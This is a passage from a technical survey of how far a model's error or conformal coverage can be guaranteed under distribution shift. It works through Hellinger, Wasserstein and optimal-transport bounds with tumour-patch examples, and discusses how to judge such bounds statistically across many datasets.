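bound = sin²(A + B), where sin²A = source error and cos B = 1 − d²

With a source error of 5% and a distance of 0.2, A is 12.9° and B is 16.3°, so the bound is sin²(29.2°), or 23.8%. The table gives the bound at other distances for two source errors.

| Hellinger distance | Bound, source error 5% | Bound, source error 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 20.0% |
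| 0.05 | 8.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 32.4% |
| 0.2 | 23.8% | 46.2% |
| 0.3 | 36.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.4 | 51.4% | 74.1% |
| 0.5 | 66.0% | 85.9% |

The bound reaches 100% at a distance of 0.88 for the first model and 0.74 for the second. These figures assume that the user knows the source error exactly. With 10,000 labelled source examples and a delta of 1%, a model with a measured source error of 5% could have a true source error as high as 6.5%, which raises the bound at a distance of 0.2 from 23.8% to 26.6%. As with Dis², the allowance for finite samples is small because the model is fixed.

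Weber and colleagues applied the certificate to models as large as BERT and the image classifier EfficientNet-B7. They report the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind on ImageNet and, on smaller tasks, much tighter certificates than earlier methods gave.

### The worst target and a natural one

The earlier tumour model, which reports tumour whenever a patch looks dark, can show where a certificate's slack comes from. Its source error is 20%, and half the source patches contain tumour. If only the class proportions change, the Hellinger distance between source and target equals the distance between their class proportions. A rise from 50% to 80% tumour gives

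1 − d² = √(0.5 × 0.8) + √(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.949

so d is about 0.23, and the certified error is 50%. The measured error would be 14%, which leaves 36 points of slack. A fall to 20% tumour is a shift of the same size, and the measured error would then be 26%, with 24 points of slack.

This slack does not come from a loose proof, because another target at the same distance reaches the bound. Suppose the misclassified patches rise from 20% to 50% of the total and nothing else changes. This target is also about 0.23 from the source, because √(0.2 × 0.5) + √(0.8 × 0.5) is again 0.949, and its error is exactly 50%. The same construction works at every distance until the bound reaches 100%, so for error rates, the certificate is the lowest number that holds for every target at that distance.

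The slack on a natural target has two parts. *Worst-case slack* is the gap between the certificate and the error on the worst target at the same distance, and a better proof could reduce it. *Natural-shift slack* is the gap between the error on that worst target and the error on the natural one, which only more information about the target can reduce. In the example, knowing that only the class proportions had changed would lower the bound from 50% to 26%.

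### Randomized inputs and the Wasserstein distance

The Hellinger distance reaches its maximum when source and target do not overlap, so a new scanner that leaves a small mark on every image makes the certificate vacuous. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the source inputs must move to become the target inputs. A slight change to every image then counts as a small shift. The limit applies to the average, so some images can change a lot if others change little.

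The method modifies the model as well as certifying it. Before each prediction, it adds a random change to the input, such as a random colour shift. Two similar images then have similar distributions of randomized versions, so the model's chance of being right can't differ much between them. The proof has three steps:

1. Pair the source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance within pairs is at most d.
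2. For each pair, the difference in expected accuracy is at most the total variation distance between the two sets of randomized versions. A function ψ of the distance within the pair limits this.
3. The function ψ rises ever more slowly with distance (it is concave), so its average over the pairs is at most ψ(d).

Accuracy therefore changes by at most ψ(d). For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(d) is erf(d / (2√2σ)), where erf is the error function from statistics. The table applies this bound to a model with 90% accuracy on randomized source inputs.

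| Distance divided by σ | Largest loss of accuracy (points) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 86.0% |
| 0.25 | 9.9 | 80.1% |
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 70.3% |
| 1 | 38.3 | 51.7% |
| 2 | 68.3 | 21.7% |

For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue intensities by powers of 2 and measure distance in the exponents. If σ is 0.5 and a new scanner makes the red channel 19% brighter, the distance is 0.25 and accuracy falls by at most 19.7 points. More noise makes ψ rise more slowly, but it also makes the images harder to classify, so the certificate starts from a lower accuracy.

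Kumar and colleagues test shifts in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation on CIFAR-10 photographs. They compare the certified accuracy with the measured accuracy of two models, one trained with these random changes and one trained without them. For small shifts, the certified accuracy is often higher than the measured accuracy of the model trained without the changes. It stays reasonably close to the measured accuracy of the model trained with them, and the two accuracies are almost equal for hue shifts.

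The certificate covers the noise-trained model with randomized inputs, but the measured curves are for models without randomized inputs, so the curves don't directly compare a bound with the quantity it bounds. A certified accuracy above a measured one therefore does not violate the bound, and the gap between the curves includes the effect of randomizing on accuracy as well as slack. Kumar and colleagues also drew the measured shifts at random, because natural changes are not adversarial, and note that an attack could lower the measured accuracy further. Attacking the randomized model at each distance would help separate the bound's slack under worst-case shifts from its slack under natural ones.

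The certificate also assumes that labels stay the same and that the shift consists only of the chosen transformation. If some target images are not recoloured versions of possible source images, the colour-shift distance is infinite. For instance, a new hospital might differ in the age of its patients or the thickness of its slides as well as in its stain.

### Conformal prediction and the coverage gap

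Later work extends distance-based bounds to models that output a set of labels. *Conformal prediction* builds such sets so that they contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The most common version has three steps:

1. Give each possible label a *nonconformity score*, for example 1 minus the model's probability for it.
2. On held-out labelled source data, called the calibration set, find the threshold that 90% of the true labels' scores do not exceed.
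3. For a new input, output every label with a score at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A patch with a 60% probability of tumour gets both labels, and one with a 95% probability gets only "tumour".

*Label coverage* is the share of inputs whose set contains the true label. It differs from the validity rate, which many papers also call coverage. If new examples come from the same distribution as the calibration set, label coverage is at least 90% on average. Under shift it can be much lower. The *coverage gap* is the absolute difference between label coverage on the source and on the target, so a rise in coverage also counts as a gap. If the model gives the true label a probability of at least 30% on only 75% of the new hospital's patches, label coverage falls from 90% to 75%, a gap of 15 points.

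### A bound on the gap from unlabelled data

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, bound the *total coverage gap*, which is the coverage gap averaged over every chosen rate from 0 to 100%. Let F_source(s) be the share of source examples whose true label has a score of at most s, and define F_target(s) in the same way. Then

total coverage gap ≤ average of |F_source(s) − F_target(s)| over the source scores s

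A looser version multiplies the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores by the highest density of the source scores. Both versions need target labels, because F_target depends on the true labels' scores.

To remove that need, Correia and Louizos use the fact that the model scores every possible label. The true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest score for that input. Replacing each true score with the lowest one gives a curve F_low that is never below F_target, and using the highest gives a curve F_high that is never above it. The distance from F_source to F_target is at most the distance from F_source to F_high plus the distance from F_high to F_target, and the same holds for F_low. When the two inequalities are averaged, the unknown curve cancels out:

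total coverage gap ≤ ½ × average of (|F_source − F_high| + |F_source − F_low| + F_low − F_high)

Suppose that at some score F_source is 0.80, F_low is 0.95 and F_high is 0.40. The formula gives ½ × (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.55) = 0.55. But F_target lies between 0.40 and 0.95, so it can't differ from F_source by more than 0.40. Whenever F_source lies between F_low and F_high, taking the larger of the first two differences at each score would give a tighter bound from the same data.

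The lowest and highest scores can be far apart, so Correia and Louizos also try a narrower pair. The lower scores use labels drawn from the model's probabilities, and would be right if those probabilities were correct on the target, an assumption much like that of average confidence. The higher scores use labels drawn uniformly at random, and would be right if the model's predictions carried no information. The true scores usually fall between the two, but this isn't guaranteed.

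The bound's main purpose is to repair the prediction sets. An algorithm reweights the calibration examples to minimise the bound, which makes their scores resemble the target's. Correia and Louizos tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs, and on iWildCam, where the camera traps differ between source and target. The table shows the measured total coverage gap, in percentage points, when the weights are chosen using the label-free counterpart of the first formula.

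| Data | Original weights | Weights from lowest and highest scores | Weights from random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 13.2 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 26.7 | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 38.8 | 28.1 | 17.3 |

They compare the bound with the measured gap for the 15 corruptions at severity 5, after reweighting. The values are in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

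| Corruption | Gap, lowest and highest | Bound | Gap, random labels | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 37.7 | 44.5 | 26.4 | 29.1 |
| Shot noise | 37.8 | 44.1 | 29.1 | 31.9 |
| Impulse noise | 37.8 | 45.0 | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| Defocus blur | 25.8 | 32.8 | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| Glass blur | 31.6 | 38.9 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Motion blur | 29.1 | 35.4 | 16.8 | 20.9 |
| Zoom blur | 25.2 | 30.6 | 15.3 | 19.0 |
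| Snow | 28.9 | 33.3 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Frost | 25.4 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| Fog | 24.6 | 29.6 | 16.6 | 20.2 |
| Brightness | 9.5 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Contrast | 32.7 | 41.3 | 11.4 | 13.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 29.8 | 35.4 | 23.2 | 27.5 |
| Pixelation | 25.7 | 31.4 | 14.7 | 18.4 |
| JPEG compression | 19.6 | 23.0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

Every average bound is above the average gap. The mean slack is 5.6 points with the lowest and highest scores and 2.9 points with random labels. The random-label bounds also put the corruptions in the same order as the measured gaps, except that frost and zoom blur are swapped. Correia and Louizos call the bounds relatively loose, but they have far less slack than any of the valid error bounds in the earlier studies.

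The bounds in the table leave out the correction for finite samples. With 300 labelled source examples and 300 unlabelled target examples, as in the main experiments, this correction would add at least 20 points to the bounds at a delta of 1%. Reweighting would make the correction larger by reducing the effective number of source examples. The reported values are also averages, so individual runs could have violated the bound.

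A second limitation is that the total gap can be much smaller than the gap at the one coverage rate a user wants. At severity 5 with the original weights, the total gap was 38.8 points, but sets meant to cover 90% of labels covered only 29.8%, a gap of about 60 points. Reweighting raised this coverage to 74.7% with the lowest and highest scores and 84.0% with random labels. (An appendix gives lower figures of 71.3% and 79.5%.) Correia and Louizos also derive a bound for a single rate, but found it loose and of limited practical use. They make a similar criticism of a bound from *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025), which has the same value at every rate.

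### A coverage bound from a classifier's error

In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2026) study data with missing values. They want 90% label coverage for each pattern of missing values, for instance among all patients who lack the same two blood tests. Their method fills the gaps in the calibration data with random draws from a fitted model, hides the values that a new patient lacks, and reweights the examples to match patients with that pattern.

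The weights depend on a density ratio, which users have to estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the reweighted data still differ from the real data, and coverage can fall by up to the total variation distance between them. With equal amounts of reweighted and real data, that distance equals 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest error any classifier can achieve at telling them apart. If e is 45%, the distance is 0.1, so coverage with a 90% target is at least 80%. The proxy A-distance is 2(1 − 2e), with a trained classifier's error in place of e.

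A trained classifier may not be the best one, so the full bound adds terms for the classifier's complexity and for sampling error. Fan and colleagues left out both terms when they plotted the bound against the measured loss of coverage on synthetic data. Most, but not all, of the points fell on the valid side of the diagonal. Their claim that this verifies the bound is too strong, because the plot tests only part of the bound and includes violations.

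The violations don't disprove the full bound either. The omitted terms might account for them, and the guarantee is for average coverage over many calibration sets, whereas each point comes from one run. In the related experiments, each run used 100 test examples, so measured coverage near 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Sampling error alone could produce a violation if the predicted loss was small.

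### Supplying the distance

A certificate can be too optimistic if the user understates the distance. With a source error of 5%, a user who assumes a Hellinger distance of 0.2 gets a bound of 23.8%, but if the true distance is 0.3, the error could be as high as 36.9%. For the randomized models, understating a small distance by a tenth of σ makes the certified accuracy about 4 points too high. In the missing-data bound, using a classifier whose error is 5 points above the lowest possible understates the possible loss of coverage by 10 points.

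The Hellinger distance is also difficult to estimate from samples. Weber and colleagues point out that any continuous distribution is at distance 1 from any finite sample, however similar the two look. They therefore define the distance between the underlying distributions and leave the user to choose its value.

Unlabelled data can at best give a lower limit on a distance that includes labels. In the earlier tumour example, the share of dark patches rises from 60% to 78%, which means the Hellinger distance to the new hospital is at least 0.14. If nothing else has changed, the distance is exactly that and the bound is 37.6%. But if the rise comes from a higher share of tumours, the distance is 0.23 and the bound is 50%.

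Fan and colleagues tested how errors in estimating the density ratio affect coverage. On synthetic data with a target of 90%, coverage was 86% without reweighting, between 89% and 90% with the exact ratio, and 93% with an estimated one. When they added noise to the estimate, coverage tended to fall as the correlation between the estimated and true ratios fell. The prediction sets tolerated moderate errors in that experiment, with coverage staying near 90% as long as the correlation was above 0.3.

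A user who can't estimate the distance can instead work out the largest shift that keeps the error bound within an acceptable limit. With a source error of 5% and an error limit of 40%, the Hellinger certificate allows a distance of up to 0.32. Deciding whether a new hospital is within that distance still requires a judgement about its labels. Records from other hospitals can show how much the share of tumours usually varies, but this variation is only one part of the distance.

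## Reading many source-target pairs together

A user who can't check a method's assumption on a new target has to rely on how the method performed elsewhere. A single source-target pair is weak evidence, whether the bound holds or fails on it, so the main studies pool results from many combinations of data and model: 90 for the Dis² bound without domain-adversarial training, 130 in the rerun by Marchant and colleagues, and 2,428 in the discourse-parsing study.

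### What a single pair can establish

One violation does not refute a bound that is allowed to fail with probability delta. If 90 independent cases each fail with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 60%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore call their bound valid in the sense that the violation rate, which is defined only for a group of cases, stays within delta, "not in the sense that each individual shift's error is upper bounded".

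A single success is also inconclusive, because a bound that fails on 30% of targets still passes one test 70% of the time, and an error bound of 100% passes every test.

If the target sample is small, even the outcome of the test is uncertain. With 68 examples and a true error of 30%, the standard error is about 5.6 points. A correct bound of 33% would then appear to fail about three times in ten, and an incorrect bound of 27% would appear to hold about as often.

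A researcher who reports only one pair can choose one that makes the method look good. When Marchant and colleagues trained new models, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gave a bound 2 points too high on one pair and 61 points too high on another, so either result alone would misrepresent the method.

A similar problem arises when a paper emphasises its best score. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models without target labels. It does this in six settings, which combine three shifts between hospitals with two ways of using source labels. It reports a rank correlation with true performance of "up to 0.943", which for six models means a perfect ranking except for one swap between neighbours. A random ranking does at least this well less than 1% of the time (6 in 720), but the best of six independent random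 rankings does so about 5% of the time. The scores for all six settings are better evidence than the maximum for the paper's claim that its rankings are consistently good.

Pooling reduces the influence of any one pair, but it doesn't remove measurement noise from every score. Measurement errors in opposite directions tend to cancel in the mean slack but add up in the MAE. If every target had 68 examples and a true error of 30%, a method that predicted the true error exactly would still have an MAE of about 4.4 points.

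### What one failure in 90 rules out

The Dis² bound's validity rate of 98.9% matches 89 valid bounds out of 90, but the count of 90 is an inference. Rosenfeld and Garg list 32 shifted targets, which would give 96 cases at three per target, and 95 valid bounds out of 96 would round to 99.0%. The count of 90 therefore fits only if the two tumour targets are missing.

If the 90 cases were independent, the exact 95% interval for the true violation rate would run from 0.03% to 6.0%. If the true rate were 6.0%, a study of this size would find at most one violation only 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with both the promised 1% and a rate six times as high.

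Rosenfeld and Garg's standard is to reject the bound's assumption if the violation rate is significantly above delta. With 90 independent cases, a delta of 1% and the usual 5% significance level, that requires at least four violations. A bound with a true violation rate of 3% would produce fewer than four in about 72% of such studies, so it would usually pass. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 independent cases with no violations, or 473 with one.

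However, the cases are not independent, because many come from the same dataset. At the other extreme, each dataset counts as one observation, classified by whether it contains a failure. The table gives the upper end of the exact 95% interval for several ways of counting.

| What counts as one observation | Observations | With a failure | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each test case | 90 | 1 | 6% |
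| Each dataset | 11 | 1 | 41% |
| Each dataset, without the tumour patches | 10 | 1 | 45% |
| Each dataset, with the four ImageNet-based ones merged | 8 | 1 | 53% |

The limits for datasets, unlike the limit for cases, apply to the share of datasets in which at least one bound fails. The table shows that eleven datasets are too few to establish how often a new dataset would have such a failure. It doesn't show that Dis² might fail on 41% of targets, because a dataset with one failure may have eight or more valid bounds.

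### Shared models, images and datasets

The 90 cases overlap because each trained model supplies a case for every shifted target in its dataset, and all of those bounds use the same measured source error. Each target also supplies a case for every training method, so an unusual sample of target images affects the cases for all three methods. Many of the networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which links cases from datasets that otherwise have little in common.

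A standard formula shows how much such overlap can matter. If n cases come from datasets with m cases each, and outcomes within a dataset have a correlation of r, the average over all the cases is about as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent cases. With 90 cases, nine per dataset and a correlation of 0.25, this gives 30. Without the concentration term, Dis² had 22 violations, a rate of 24.4%. Its standard error would be 4.5 points with 90 independent cases, but 7.8 points with the equivalent of 30. The correlation of 0.25 is only an illustration, because the published scores don't reveal the real value.

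Training more models on the same data helps only up to a point. With ten datasets and a correlation of 0.25, the formula gives at most 40 independent cases, however many models a researcher trains. With six datasets, as in the discourse-parsing study, the limit is 24, although transfers between datasets make the overlap there more complicated than the formula assumes. Once each dataset has several models, adding datasets therefore helps more than adding models.

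Overlap also weakens evidence against a bound. *ODD* had six violations in 91 cases, which would be very unlikely at a true violation rate of 1% if the cases were independent. But a dataset with three targets and three training methods produces nine cases, so all six violations could come from one dataset. Six violations spread across six datasets would be much stronger evidence of a general fault.

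One remedy is to resample whole datasets. A researcher draws eleven datasets at random from the original eleven, allowing repeats, keeps all the cases in each, and recalculates the score. The spread of scores over thousands of draws shows how much the result depends on the choice of datasets. This works reasonably well for MAE because every case contributes to it.

Resampling datasets works badly when failures are rare. If only one dataset contains a violation, about 35% of the draws omit that dataset and have a violation rate of zero. Draws that include it more than three times are rare, so the 95% interval runs from zero to only about 3%. That is narrower than the interval for independent cases, even though the method is supposed to allow for dependence. Resampling also can't produce kinds of failure that the original datasets lack, and if they contained no violations, the interval would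 be zero to zero.

For rare failures, a count by dataset is more informative than a resampled interval. Researchers can also leave out a whole dataset when they choose a correction or threshold, as Rosenfeld and Garg did in their tests of adjusted estimators. If they left out random cases instead, they could choose the correction or threshold using one target and test it on another from the same dataset.

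### What an average can hide

Even a precise average violation rate can mislead if the failures share a cause. Suppose a bound fails in 4 of 90 cases, a rate of 4.4%. If all four failures are among 18 cases of severe shift, the rate is 22% for those cases and zero for the rest. The confidence-based estimators similarly underestimate error most where it is highest.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows such patterns by plotting each estimate's absolute error against pseudo-label shift, the mismatch in class proportions that COT partly corrects for. It compares average confidence with a method called POT, which also uses the class proportions from the training data. Most of POT's errors stay below 10 points, and they depend less on the size of the shift than those of average confidence. POT's advantage grew with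 the shift, which an overall MAE would not show.

Plotting bounds against measured target error needs more care because the measurement is noisy. The cases with the highest measured error include samples that contain more mistakes than usual by chance, so their bounds will look too low more often than they are. The effect is largest for small samples. Researchers can avoid it by using one half of the labelled target data to group cases by error and the other half to check the bounds.

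Mixing training methods causes a different problem, because the pooled violation rate can hide large differences between them. Dis² failed in 1 of 90 non-adversarial cases and 15 of 60 adversarial ones, which gives a pooled rate of 11% that is far from the rate for either group. The pooled rate also depends on how many methods of each kind the researchers ran. With one adversarial method instead of two, and the same failure rates, it would have been about 7%. Rosenfeld and Garg avoid this by reporting the groups separately.

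Datasets with more targets also get more weight. The four BREEDS datasets supply 12 of the 30 shifted targets behind the 90 cases, so photographs from ImageNet's categories get 40% of the weight in every average. A hospital might care more about the two tumour targets, which may not be in the average.

The mean slack of 15 points also covers targets of very different sizes, and the concentration term is several times larger for the smallest than for the largest. So a user with plenty of data should expect less slack than the published average, and a user with very little should expect more. Rosenfeld and Garg attribute some of the loosest bounds to small target samples.

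### The case for averages: 10,000 networks

Researchers have argued longer about averages in a related field, the study of *generalization measures*. These are quantities, often taken from error bounds, that should rise and fall with the gap between a network's training error and its error on new data from the same distribution. This problem involves no distribution shift, but it presents the same difficulty of judging a predictor from many trained models.

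In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) objected that most papers tested a proposed measure on only a few models. They tested about 40 measures on more than 10,000 image classifiers, which they trained on two datasets while varying seven training choices, such as depth, batch size and learning rate.

They start with *Kendall's tau*, which is an average score over all pairs of networks. A pair scores 1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

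If deeper networks have larger gaps, a measure that only detects depth will rank many pairs correctly, which raises its tau. To correct for this, Jiang and colleagues compute tau within small groups of networks that differ in just one training choice. They average the results for each choice, then average across the seven choices to get a score called Psi. On their networks, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random had a tau of 0.362 but a Psi of only 0.11.

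In this controlled comparison, the measures that did best were related to the sharpness of a solution (how quickly the loss rises when the weights change). Many measures based on the size of the weights did poorly, and some were negatively correlated with the gap. Jiang and colleagues warn that such results can mislead if the set of models is artificial or if only one or two choices vary. They describe Psi as only a small step towards identifying causes.

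*Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022) applies a similar design to shifted data in image classification, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. It repeats the warning that a correlation may be an artefact when researchers vary only a few training choices, because those choices could change both the measure and the error. The warning also applies to bounds under shift. If FixMatch lowered both the target error and the critic's discrepancy, a plot that mixed training methods would show a correlation between bound and error even if the bound could not rank models trained the same way.

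### The case for the worst environment

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) also relies on large experiments but objects to averaging their results. It argues that a theory of generalization should predict reasonably well across the whole range it claims to cover, so the paper judges a measure by its worst result in that range.

They compare networks within an *environment*, a pair of training set-ups that differ in one respect, such as having two layers or three. They train ten networks with different random seeds for each set-up, which gives 100 comparisons per environment. The *sign-error* is the share of comparisons in which the measure predicts the wrong direction of change in the gap, with larger differences in the gap given more weight. The *robust sign-error* is the highest sign-error in any environment. A measure with a sign-error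 of 5% in 19 environments and 100% in another has an average sign-error of just under 10%, but a robust sign-error of 100%.

In a test of 24 measures with over 1.6 million comparisons, every measure, including some with good averages, had a sign-error of 100% in at least one environment.

Dziugaite and colleagues then looked for smaller families of environments in which a measure was reliable, which an average over all environments can't show. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some based on the size of the weights rose when they should have fallen, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. For changes in depth, a measure derived from PAC-Bayesian theory failed mainly on CIFAR-10.

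They also removed environments in which the networks' gaps differed too little to distinguish from noise, because even an excellent measure could have ranked those networks wrongly by chance. Only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied network width remained. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues did not apply such a filter and most of their networks used dropout (randomly switching off units during training), while none in the later study did.

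Worst-case scores depend on how many environments researchers test. The maximum can only stay the same or rise as they add more, so a measure can look worse in a thorough study than in a small one. One mislabelled dataset or failed training run can also determine the score. Dziugaite and colleagues report both the maximum and the 90th percentile, which shows how a measure does if users exclude the worst tenth of environments.

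### Later arguments about universal measures

A theoretical result suggests that no measure could have passed the strictest version of this test. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether a bound can be close to the true error for every training algorithm and data distribution. They consider bounds that depend only on the training data and the resulting classifier, in settings where the available classifiers are too flexible for any algorithm to learn reliably from the amount of training data.

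The idea behind their negative answer takes three steps:

1. Take any valid bound of this kind, and consider an algorithm that chooses, among all classifiers that fit the training data, the one with the lowest bound.
2. No algorithm can learn every possible labelling rule in this setting, so for some rule the chosen classifier has a high error. Its bound must therefore be high.
3. The true rule also fits the training data, and its bound is at least as high because the algorithm chose the lowest. Yet the true rule's error is zero, so the bound is very loose for an algorithm that happens to return it.

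A sharper theorem applies when the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension. Any estimate of this kind is then off by at least about 12.5 points for at least 49% of combinations of algorithm and distribution. If an algorithm learns well enough over a rich class of problems, even a bound that also uses knowledge of the algorithm can't be tight for all of them. Gastpar and colleagues recommend studying specific combinations of algorithm and distribution, but acknowledge that their results can be read in other ways.

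A worst-case failure counts against a bound when the bound's stated assumption holds across the range of environments considered. If that range is unlimited, every measure is certain to fail somewhere, so a failure provides no information about the particular measure.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, change one detail of training that barely affects a network's test error and check whether the measure stays equally stable. Averages and maxima over existing models don't test this. The path norm, a popular measure, was not stable. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, it started at about 100,000 with one optimizer and was near 0.1 with another at the same learning rate. Reducing the second optimizer's learning rate brought it back above 100,000.

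A PAC-Bayesian measure was more stable but gave almost the same values for three image datasets that clearly differed in difficulty. A method that returned 60% for every target would also fail to distinguish easy targets from hard ones.

Zhang and Louis consider the objection that a measure should depend on the optimizer, because different optimizers can produce different classifiers. They reply that a measure should change when, and only when, the predictions or the test error change. They want authors to report such checks for any new measure.

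The same check would work for bounds under shift. A researcher could retrain the tumour model with several seeds and learning rates, keep the versions with nearly the same target error, and see how much their bounds differ. The Dis² testbed used one architecture and one tuned set of basic training settings per dataset, so its averages provide little evidence about how much bounds vary between such versions.

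### Which average a guarantee allows

Both sides of the debate are partly right about probabilistic bounds, which combine an average with a worst case. Under the Dis² theorem, the bound fails for at most a fraction delta of random samples on each pair where the assumption holds. This limit averages over samples, but it applies to every such pair, including the worst. The robust score of Dziugaite and colleagues has the same form, since it averages over random seeds within each environment and then takes the maximum over environments.

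The published violation rate instead averages over pairs, usually with one sample from each. Suppose a bound fails on 90% of samples from one pair and never fails on the other 89. Its expected violation rate is the promised 1%, even though it fails far more often than that on one pair. A study with one sample per pair can't distinguish this bound from one that fails on 1% of samples from each of the 90 pairs.

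The right test is to draw many samples from each pair, calculate each pair's violation rate, and look at the highest rates. Taking the worst single outcome would be wrong too, because even a bound that met its stated confidence level on every pair would fail at least once in most studies with 90 independent cases. Researchers could approximate the right test by splitting the larger labelled datasets into many smaller samples. Retraining the critic every time would require a lot of computation, but keeping it fixed and redrawing only the held-out data, to which the theorem applies, would require much less.

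### The user's single shift

The main difficulty for someone about to deploy a model remains that they face one shift, which may be unlike any in the study. A violation rate of 1% would be their probability of failure only if their target were like a random draw from the same population as the benchmark datasets. But researchers choose those datasets because they have labels and other studies use them. Even the interval with a 41% upper limit assumes that the eleven datasets are a random sample of the datasets users will meet.

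One reason to expect a mismatch is that most research on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). The paper studies changes in population that occur together with faults in the data. For example, a new hospital could have both older patients and a badly adjusted scanner.

Agreement between several estimators is also only weak evidence that they are accurate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that existing methods take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose behaviour becomes biased under shift. If that model is confidently wrong, confidence-based estimates can all be too optimistic. The paper's method adds evidence from a separate, broadly trained model.

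Rosenfeld and Garg ask when to trust a method that has worked in every observed setting. They compare this question to David Hume's problem of induction and leave it open. Researchers and users can still reduce the difference between the benchmark and the new target in four ways.

The first is to divide the results into groups that a user can recognise without labels, for example by training method, sample size or how easily a domain classifier separates source from target. A user can then look at the group most similar to their own case. However, smaller groups give less precise estimates. If 90 independent cases split into three groups of 30 and one group has no failures, the exact 95% interval for that group's failure rate still reaches 11.6%.

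The second is to publish every point, with its dataset, model, target sample size, bound and measured error. A validity rate of 98.9% doesn't show which dataset a failure came from. With the individual points, users can check whether the failures come from cases like theirs, and other researchers can recalculate the averages with different weights.

The third is to state the assumption, so that users can argue about whether it holds on their target. This is how Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the failures after domain-adversarial training. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* gives another example. If only the class proportions change, prediction sets with a separate threshold for each class, set on source data, keep their coverage close to the chosen rate. A hospital with reason to believe that only the class proportions differ among its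 own patients has better grounds for relying on that coverage than any average over photographs could give it.

The fourth is to label some of the new data. Suppose a method gives a bound of 36%, and pathologists label 100 randomly chosen target patches. If the model is wrong on 50 of them, the bound is almost certainly invalid, since a true error of 36% or less would produce 50 or more mistakes less than 1% of the time.

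Those labels can also replace the bound. With n random labelled target examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives

target error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/delta) / (2n))

At a delta of 1% and 100 labels, the added term is 15.2 points, about the same as the mean slack of the Dis² bound. This guarantee needs no critic and no assumption about how source and target are related. It does require the labelled patches to be a random sample of those the model will see, which would no longer be true if the scanner or patients later changed.
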